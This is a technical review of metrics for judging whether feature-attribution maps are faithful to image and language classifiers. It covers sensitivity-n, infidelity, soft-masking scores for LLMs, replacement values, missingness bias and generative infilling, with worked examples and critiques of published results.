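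Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $f$ is the classifier's output and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. On the small classifier, setting feature 2 to zero lowers the logit from 5 to 3. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers it by 3, and setting both to zero lowers it by 5. Gradient times input predicts all three changes correctly. The gradient correctly predicts the fall of 3 for feature 1, but it predicts a fall of 1 for feature 2 and of 4 for both.

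Interactions between features make the property impossible to satisfy in full. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-1 requires the scores (1, 1). Removing both also lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the classifier behaves linearly. They therefore measured how nearly each method satisfies it:

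1. Choose a set size $n$.
2. Draw 100 random sets of $n$ features.
3. For each set, add up the scores, then remove the features and record the fall in output.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the sums and the falls, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line.
5. Repeat for other values of $n$, and average over many inputs.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, call nearly the same quantity faithfulness correlation:

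$$\mu_F = \underset{|S| = n}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

They fix the number of features they replace and allow any replacement value, whereas Ancona and colleagues varied the number from one to about 80% of the features and always replaced them with zero.

The faithfulness estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, removes features one at a time and needs no random sets:

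$$\underset{i}{\mathrm{corr}}\big(\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Occlusion calculates its scores this way too, so it gets a perfect 1 if it uses the same replacement value and output as the metric. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, saw this effect on 32 datasets, though with logistic regressions and tree ensembles rather than neural networks. They grouped the models by F1-score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. Feature Ablation, which is occlusion for table columns, averaged 0.79 to 0.99 on the faithfulness estimate across these groups, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP. When they removed features in order of importance and measured the area under the curve, the two methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04. Most of Feature Ablation's lead on the faithfulness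 estimate therefore probably comes from sharing the metric's procedure.

All these correlations can be perfect even when the property they approximate does not hold. Doubling every score leaves them unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every score, because each set contains the same number of features and every sum shifts by the same amount. For the small classifier, subtracting 10 from each score in the correct map (3, 2) gives (−7, −8), which still gets a perfect correlation even though both features now appear as evidence against the class.

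How the correlation changes with $n$ is still informative. In every experiment by Ancona and colleagues, the correlation for occlusion declined as the sets grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients, or DeepLIFT, a faster approximation, for capturing the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method had a nearly perfect correlation at almost every set size. This suggests that the network was close to linear, with each word contributing independently of its context.

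### Infidelity and the units of a score

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. The tester draws a random perturbation $I$, which lists how much to subtract from each feature. Multiplying each amount by the feature's score and adding up the products gives a predicted fall in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better:

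$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Setting feature 2 of the small classifier to zero reduces that feature by 2, so $I$ = (0, 2). The gradient (3, 1) predicts that the output will fall by 2 × 1 = 2, which is correct. Gradient times input (3, 2) predicts a fall of 2 × 2 = 4, which is double the actual fall. Gradient times input scored better under Sensitivity-n on the same classifier and masked input.

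The two metrics disagree because they need scores in different units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains, a gradient is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output. Multiplying by the input $I$ converts a gradient into a contribution. If the scores are already contributions, this step multiplies by the input twice.

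An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that gradients and contributions are both useful. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows that the next dollar should go into the second. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000. The faithfulness estimate is 1 for the contributions and −1 for the gradient, although the gradient correctly shows where to invest next.

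Yeh and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing gradient-like maps, which they call local, only with one another, and contribution maps, which they call global, only with one another. For the global maps they change the formula, so that a binary mask $z$, with a 1 for each removed feature, takes the place of $I$ in the product:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(z^{T}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

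This makes the predicted output change a sum of scores, as in sensitivity-n, and gradient times input then predicts the small classifier's output changes correctly. Anyone who calculates infidelity with ready-made software should check which form it uses, because either form gives a plausible number.

Yeh and colleagues also rescale each map before scoring it. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write out the multiplier, which is the one that minimises the error:

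$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[I^{T}\phi\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^{T}\phi)^2\big]}$$

Rescaling does not correct a units error, because $\beta$ is a single number and the conversion differs from feature to feature. If the tester removes either feature of the small classifier with equal probability, gradient times input has an infidelity of 2 under the original formula. The best multiplier, 0.68, lowers this to 0.72, whereas the gradient has an infidelity of 0.

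### How the choice of perturbation selects a winner

The formula for infidelity does not specify the distribution of the perturbation $I$, and Yeh and colleagues show that this choice largely determines which attribution method scores best. If the perturbation makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best possible map approaches the gradient. If it sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map, once converted to contributions, matches occlusion. If it removes random sets of features, with a particular weighting of set sizes, Shapley values are best. A low infidelity therefore means that a map predicts the effects of one family of perturbations, and a report of the score is incomplete unless it specifies that family.

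For photographs, Yeh and colleagues preferred to remove random squares rather than single pixels, because removing one pixel takes away little information while its neighbours remain. They also calculated the map with the lowest possible infidelity for this perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, that map scored 2.27, against 5.78 for KernelSHAP and 16.03 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison favours that map because it was the only one optimized for the metric. When they used the perturbation for Shapley values, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the theory predicts.

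Infidelity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Integrated Gradients scored 16.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet, but infidelity is measured in squared units of output, and the two networks' outputs may be on different scales. A map of zeros would provide a baseline, because its infidelity is the average squared change in output. No map scaled by its best multiplier can score worse than this, so dividing by the baseline would put every such score between 0 and 1. For the mismatched map on the small classifier, this turns 0.72 into 0.11.

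Yeh and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether attribution maps with lower infidelity are more useful to people. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 participants to infer from attribution maps which half of the image each network used. The gradient, its SmoothGrad version and Integrated Gradients had infidelities of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.35, and participants were right 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The map with the lowest possible infidelity had a value of 0.00, and participants using it were right 88% of the time. However, the perturbation for that map removed one half of the image at a time, so its design already included the two possible answers. Participants' accuracy differed too little across the other three maps to support a relationship between infidelity and usefulness.

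### What random sets of features sample

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features and 306,936 possible pairs of features. Larger sets are far too numerous to enumerate, so testers use samples. Ancona and colleagues drew 100 sets per input and set size, and Yeh and colleagues drew 1,000 perturbations per input. Bhatt and colleagues warn that their sampled estimates may be inaccurate.

The number of pixels removed together determines which property of the classifier the test measures. Removing a single pixel usually barely changes the output, and redundant evidence looks irrelevant. When nearly all pixels are removed, the output may have reached its minimum, so it falls by about the same amount whichever pixels are removed, leaving little variation to correlate with the attribution scores. At intermediate set sizes, the output change combines the effects of individual pixels with interactions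 between them. A faithfulness correlation therefore describes a map only at the chosen set size, and the ranking of two maps can reverse at another size.

Gevaert and colleagues attribute noise in sensitivity-n on large images to the number of possible sets, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels. That cannot be the whole reason. The error of a sampled correlation depends mainly on the number of draws, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and the tester makes $k$ draws, the typical error is roughly

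$$\frac{1 - \rho^2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

When the correlation is near zero, its standard error is about 0.1 with 100 draws and about 0.03 with 1,000, regardless of image size.

A more likely cause is that random sets of scattered pixels resemble one another. Suppose a dog covers 30% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and each draw removes 1,000 pixels. About 95% of draws will remove between 270 and 330 pixels of the dog. Because nearly every draw damages the dog to about the same extent, the sums of scores differ little, and accidental effects of the pattern of removed pixels can account for much of the variation in output. The true correlation is then small compared with an error of 0.1.

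This account also fits the remedy proposed by Gevaert and colleagues, Seg-Sensitivity-n, which divides the photograph into segments of similar pixels and removes random sets of segments. Each draw therefore either removes the dog's head or leaves it in place. They calculated Sensitivity-n and Seg-Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images and measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance. The ratio was much higher for Seg-Sensitivity-n on the three datasets of large photographs and somewhat higher on the datasets of small images. However, the segment version is a coarser test, because rearranging the scores within a segment does not affect the result.

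Sampling noise matters most for judgements about a single map. Averaging over 1,000 inputs, as Ancona and colleagues did, reduces an error of 0.1 in each score to about 0.003. The average can be a reliable basis for ranking attribution methods even if the score for any one photograph is too noisy to be much use.

### What completeness guarantees

When $n$ equals the total number of features, sensitivity-n becomes completeness, which requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in output between the input and the reference input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy it by design. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so it rules out the map (−7, −8), which the correlations do not. It does not determine how that sum is divided among the features. For the small classifier, (3, 2) is complete, but so are (0, 5) and (100, −95).

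Even a sensible division of the output change among features doesn't determine much of the classifier's behaviour. Take two models with a single feature, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both when $x$ goes from 0 to 1. But at $x = 1$, a small increase in the feature raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

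Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They assume that the attribution method is complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. They also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, a user can do no better than random guessing when inferring from the scores how the model would respond to changes in a feature. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and extends to tasks such as finding spurious features or advising an applicant on how to reverse a decision.

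Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is misleading. The theorem limits what users can infer from the method's scores. It is a worst-case result, which shows that the inference can fail for some models in the class, not that it fails for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide which behaviour they care about, then run the model repeatedly on inputs changed in the relevant ways. Infidelity and sensitivity-n do this for the changes they sample, so a good score on either metric supports predictions about similar changes but not about others.

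### Soft masking in language models

For language models, Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to use attribution scores as probabilities. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the tester keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. Over many random masks, a token with a score of 0.8 survives 80% of the time. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for the next token, $p$ for the original text and $p'$ for the masked text, using the Hellinger distance:

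$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \big(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when tokens survive with probability equal to their scores, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they disappear with that probability. Higher is better for both.

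Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose two maps of a four-token text have scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Soft-NS keeps 1.2 tokens on average with the first map and 3 with the second, so the second has an advantage simply because more of the text survives. The second also has an advantage on Soft-NC, where its high scores remove more of the text.

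The problem was clear on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept an average of 80 tokens and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and reached 0.089. Random scores beat all six established methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better, keeping 62 tokens and reaching 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each map so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

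$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. With $\pi$ = 0.5, the first map in the example becomes about (0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) and the second about (0.77, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41). Both now keep two tokens on average, and the first still has the sharper contrast. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks per input at each target, and report the area under the curve. The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, no longer test the original values exactly. For example, squaring every score in a map leaves the results unchanged, because the new $\alpha$ is half the old one.

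The averages below cover three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Value Zeroing and ReAGent perturb tokens and observe the output, and Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution method | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
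| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

The correction works well for sufficiency, where random scores now come last on both models. It works much less well for comprehensiveness. Random scores still beat three real methods on Llama and two on Mistral, and they have the highest π-Soft-NC on one of the Mistral datasets, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

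Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, but Huang and Chan chose how many of the network's layers it uses by looking at these same metrics. Its lead on Llama also depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.550 and come fourth, behind Value Zeroing at 0.568.

Grad-ELLM scores 2.398 on BoolQ, which means that removing part of the text changed the output more than twice as much as removing all of it. Loss of evidence alone can hardly explain this. Scattering zeroed embeddings through a passage probably also disrupts the model, which raises the map's π-Soft-NC score.

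## How the replacement value changes the score

To remove a feature, a tester might zero an embedding in a language model or black out part of a photograph. Choosing a different replacement value can change how the same attribution maps rank on the same classifier.

### What fixed replacements leave behind

The simplest replacements need no generative model. They differ in how much of the original content they keep and in what they add to the image.

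| Replacement | What survives in the removed region | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing, except where the image was already dark | Flat patches with hard edges |
| Mean colour of the dataset | Nothing, except where the image was close to that colour | Flat patches, often with softer edges |
| Mean colour of each region | The rough layout of colours | A mosaic effect |
| Blur | Broad shapes and colours | An unnatural lack of detail |
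| Random noise | Nothing | Speckle that photographs rarely contain |
| Shuffled pixels | The image's colours, and its rough layout if the shuffling is local | Speckle in the image's own colours |

The names of replacement values can be misleading. For example, many image classifiers subtract the training set's mean colour from their input, so a zero inserted after that step represents the mean colour, not black.

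*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring the segments of an image. Any single colour hid more from the classifier than filling each segment with its own mean colour, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. Thousands of small segments in their mean colours amount to a low-resolution copy of the photograph. Blur has the same weakness. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. If a deletion test leaves that much information in the image, the class probability may stay high even after the tester removes the features the classifier relies on, and a good map will get a poor score.

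### The reversal in a linear classifier

As the small classifier with weights (3, 1) and input (1, 2) has shown, the ranking can change even when nothing survives in the removed region and no input is unfamiliar. In a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r$ lowers the logit by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

On the small classifier, the two features tie at a replacement value of 0.5, and the order reverses above it.

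| Replacement value | Fall in logit, feature 1 | Fall in logit, feature 2 | Best feature to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Feature 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Feature 2 |

When deleted features are replaced with zeros, the average logit along the deletion curve is 2.33 if feature 1 is deleted first and 2.67 if feature 2 is. When they are replaced with 0.9, the averages are 4.43 and 4.17. A lower average is better, so gradient times input, which ranks feature 1 first, gets the best possible deletion score with zeros and the worst possible with 0.9.

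In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) claim that for linear models, with zeros as the replacement, a map gets the lowest possible deletion score if it ranks the features by $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all do this. They also claim that if the tester instead adds random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, to each "removed" feature, the best maps rank features by weight alone, as saliency and SmoothGrad do in a linear model.

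The first claim is correct, but the second is the wrong way round. Noise between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2, so adding it to a set $S$ of features changes the expected logit by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Replacing a feature that has a positive weight raises the expected logit. On the small classifier, the expected logit rises from 5 to 6.5 and then to 7 if the feature with the larger weight is replaced first, and from 5 to 5.5 and then to 7 if the feature with the smaller weight is replaced first. Lower deletion scores are better, so ranking the features by weight gives the worst order.

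The paper's appendix shows how this happened. Both proofs reduce the deletion score to a weighted sum over the features and derive an order meant to minimize it. Zeroing a feature subtracts its contribution, but the proof for zeros omits the minus sign. It also misapplies the rearrangement inequality, which gives the orders that make such a sum largest and smallest, and the two errors cancel out. The proof for added noise also misapplies the inequality, but noise involves no minus sign, so no second error cancels the first.

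The broader conclusion still holds. The best order depends on $w_i x_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ in the other, so a map that is optimal for one will generally not be optimal for the other. But the second claim is no reason to expect saliency to do well when the replacement is noise. It also concerns adding noise to pixels, whereas the paper's experiments replace the removed pixels with noise. In a linear model, replacing a feature with this noise has the same average effect as replacing it with 0.5, which produces a tie on the small classifier.

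### How rankings vary on image classifiers

For their main experiments, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images. They scored the methods with 11 replacements:

- zero, a random colour, and the mean and median colours of the dataset
- the mean colour of the image
- uniform and normally distributed noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
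- two spectral replacements, which treat the image as a sum of waves and scramble either the waves' strengths or their positions

The deletion rankings varied widely with the replacement value. The insertion rankings, which Picard and colleagues calculated from 14,000 attribution maps, varied much less. They suspected that insertion was more stable because its score depended on masked images unfamiliar to the network, in which case stability might not be a good reason to prefer it. They measured the unfamiliarity of each masked image as the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it.

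One proposed explanation is that every insertion test starts from an image very unfamiliar to the network, whichever replacement value is used, so the methods that score best are those whose first few inserted pixels produce something the network can recognise. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM's solid patches score well on insertion.

However, the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes where the area under the curve accumulates rather than where the attribution methods differ. If all the maps gain the same area on unfamiliar images, that area has no effect on their ranking. The deletion figure also follows partly from how the area is calculated, since the logit is high while the photograph is nearly intact and those early steps therefore contribute most of the area. Recalculating the insertion rankings from only the more familiar images would be a more direct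 test.

Picard and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 maps. Deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion was less stable than on the ResNet50, so insertion is not stable in general.

### Removing information without creating strange images

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the masked image similar to the classifier's training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell as the replacement spread across the image, and similarity by the same nearest-neighbour distance as before. The fixed replacements that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. The two measures are not independent, because dissimilarity alone can lower the logits, and this fall would count as removed information.

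A replacement can also carry information for the network, even if it looks empty to a person. When Picard and colleagues tested the ResNet50 on images that contained only the replacement, it classified most of them with high confidence.

They therefore create a separate replacement for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the biases of the last layer determine the logits:

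$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, turns a set of waves into an image. The strengths of the waves, $r$, stay fixed at their dataset average, which gives the image a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. The optimiser changes only the waves' positions, $\varphi$. The tester then copies pixels from the finished image $x^*$ into the removed regions. The images that Picard and colleagues made for nine networks look very different from one another.

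This replacement achieved a better trade-off than the fixed ones, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. Some of that advantage is built into the method. Driving the activations to zero almost guarantees low logits, and it limits the optimised image's distance from the training data to at most the distance between zero and the nearest training image's representation. Neither guarantee extends to a half-masked photograph, which combines pieces of the optimised image and the original. The optimiser may also miss the best solution, and a better trade-off does not by itself show that the test will identify the more faithful of two maps.

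Picard and colleagues insist on using the same optimised image for every photograph because a replacement generated from the surrounding pixels could restore the evidence the tester wanted to remove, such as the snow behind a husky.

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, avoid the problem by not replacing anything. They object that patches of the mean colour create sharp contrasts that the classifier never learned to process. Their test instead shifts every pixel slightly, in proportion to its attribution score, and measures the loss of accuracy. The plain gradient did best, as expected, since it is also the best map on infidelity when the perturbations are tiny. The test measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes rather than how much each feature contributes.

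### Combining both removal orders

Another approach is to look for a score that depends less on the choice of replacement. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering under 40 set-ups, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The set-ups combined five replacements, four numbers of image segments (from 25 to 5,000) and two ResNet50 networks. The replacements were the mean colour, a colour sampled from the image, patches from another photograph, a filter that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, and content generated by a diffusion model.

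Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods that removed the most important segments first, Integrated Gradients ranked first when the tester replaced them with patches from another photograph and last when the tester used generated content. Removing the least important segments first reversed these two results. A developer could present almost any method as the best by choosing the right set-up.

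Blücher and colleagues removed segments in random order and calculated $R$, the average probability of the original class along the resulting curve. $R$ does not depend on any attribution map, so it shows how much the replacement itself affects the prediction, regardless of which segments are replaced. The choice of replacement changed $R$ by about 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of segments, 0.06 for the network and 0.04 for the shape of the segments.

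$R$ also limits how far a good map's score can differ from that of random order. If a harsh replacement gives an $R$ of 0.2, removing the most important segments first can lower the average probability by at most 0.2 compared with random order, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Removing the least important first can raise it by at most 0.8. With a mild replacement and an $R$ of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Consistent with these limits, as $R$ increased in the experiments, the differences between methods grew when the most important segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

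Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random order together, which makes $R$ cancel out:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (\mathrm{LIF} - R) + (R - \mathrm{MIF}) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

MIF and LIF are the average probabilities when the most and the least influential segments, respectively, are removed first. SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain, and its highest possible value is 1 for any replacement. It is essentially the area between the two curves, which Samek and colleagues measured in 2015, but with a new argument in its favour.

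The 40 set-ups produced only seven different rankings on this score, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate scores.

The combined score still favours methods that use the same replacement as the test. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps with the filter, Shapley values calculated with the same filter scored 0.47, and those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40. Even without the shared filter, Shapley values scored higher than layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the gradient-based and related methods, which scored 0.35.

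Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found that the rankings still changed with the replacement. They describe the combined score as no more stable than deletion or insertion, and suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove enough information. The longer list could also explain the difference, since seven entries can appear in 5,040 orders and twelve in 479 million, which makes a change somewhere much more likely. So could their use of logits, which have no fixed upper and lower limits, because the argument about $R$ depends on those limits.

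The combined score is probably still better than either removal order alone for comparing methods under several replacement values. However, its stability is not evidence that the ranking is right, since an alphabetical ranking of the methods would also be stable.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied how fixed replacements affect a classifier's predictions, and called the effect missingness bias. A classifier with this bias responds to the pattern of replaced regions instead of to the rest of the image.

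Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For the ResNet, they painted the squares black. A vision transformer labels each patch with its position and can process any number of patches, so they could leave out the removed squares instead of replacing them.

As black squares covered more of the image, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which looks something like a photograph covered in black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original one. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. The transformer kept most of its predictions, and when one did change, the new class was usually related to the old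 one, as when "flatworm" became "sea slug".

To see how this affects evaluation, Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. For each network, they compared four maps: its own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random starting point, one from the other architecture, and one with random scores. They then removed the top-ranked squares and counted how many predictions changed.

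On the transformer, its own map did best, followed by the map from its near-twin, while the other two changed few predictions. On the ResNet, all four maps did about equally well, so the deletion test could not distinguish a real map from a random one. The maps themselves may be part of the reason, because LIME had also used black squares to produce them. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet with different replacement colours, the maps agreed with one another only slightly more than random maps did. Retraining the ResNet on partly blacked-out images allowed the test to distinguish the ResNet's own map from the others.

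Replacing the squares with the mean colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blur and very large squares reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Leaving out squares explains only part of the transformer's advantage, because the transformer also had much less bias than the ResNet when both received black squares. Not all convolutional networks have this problem. Blücher and colleagues tested two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture. The one trained with a modern procedure on heavily altered images still predicted the right class when the mean colour covered large parts of the photograph, while the one with standard training did not.

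A tester should check how much the replacement itself affects the particular classifier. Removing features in random order tests this and takes little computation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes a random ordering in its pixel-flipping tests for this purpose. If random removal lowers the class probability about as fast as removal guided by the attribution maps, the test mostly measures damage from the replacement. Blücher and colleagues found that with the harshest replacements, random order even scored better than established methods.

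For a vision transformer, dropping image patches is better than filling them with a replacement value, but it makes the test coarser. Jain and colleagues had to drop a whole patch whenever any part of it belonged to a removed region, so differences between pixels within a patch do not affect the score.

### Replacement values with clinical meaning

In medical images, a value that looks neutral may be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where some disorders appear as an absence of the normal pressure waves. The diseased region then has values near zero, so Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives it almost no score, even if the classifier relies on it.

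In a masking test, replacing the diseased region with zeros would hardly change the recording, so a map that correctly highlighted that region would seem wrong. Replacing a healthy pressure wave with zeros could create a symptom and raise the predicted probability of disease. Chest X-rays present a similar problem, because a collapsed lung can show up as a missing boundary.

Geiger and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a reference input. It should give the classifier little evidence of the disease, be a plausible medical image, and resemble the patient's own image. Zeros can meet the first condition but not the other two, so Geiger and colleagues used generated healthy versions of each image instead. The share of the attribution that falls outside the region marked as diseased measures plausibility, not faithfulness. When the best generated reference replaced zeros, this share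 dropped from 85% to 72% on the pressure recordings, from 92% to 85% on chest X-rays, and from 65% to 60% on brain scans.

They also ran masking tests with several replacement values and included a control. For the control, they took the Integrated Gradients map computed with a baseline of zeros and erased everything outside the marked region. If the classifier relied on the disease and the replacement removed it cleanly, masking according to this map should have made the classifier's confidence fall quickly. Confidence did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets.

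One possible explanation is that the classifiers also use information from outside the marked region. For example, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a brain tumour dataset in which the anatomy around the tumour and the choice of slice help to predict the tumour type. The other possible explanation is that replacing pixels disturbed the classifiers so much that the choice of pixels made little difference. Geiger and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, so they did not use masking tests to judge the faithfulness of their maps.

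## Scoring with inputs rebuilt from what the mask keeps

Blank or blurred patches can disrupt a classifier's output as much as the loss of evidence does, so some evaluators rebuild the masked input before giving it to the classifier. They can use a generative model to fill in the masked part of a photograph, or convert an edited spectrogram back into audio. The rebuilt input is closer to the classifier's training data, but the output then also depends on how the input was rebuilt.

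### Filling the hole from its surroundings

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, introduced FIDO, an attribution method that fills removed regions with generated content, and tested attribution maps in the same way. They wanted to know the average class probability over everything that could plausibly occupy a removed region $r$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p_G(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

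Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image, and $p_G$ is the generative model's distribution over possible fills. Their test approximates this for a growing hole:

1. Remove the pixels with the highest attribution scores.
2. Give the incomplete image to the generative model, which paints the hole to match its surroundings. The kept pixels stay as they were.
3. Run the classifier and record the log-odds of the class, $\log p - \log(1-p)$.
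4. Remove more pixels and repeat, until the model has filled the whole image.
5. Count the pixels needed to reach a given share of the total fall in log-odds. Fewer is better.

For example, if the log-odds fall from 6 to −2, the halfway point is 2, where the class still has a probability of 0.88.

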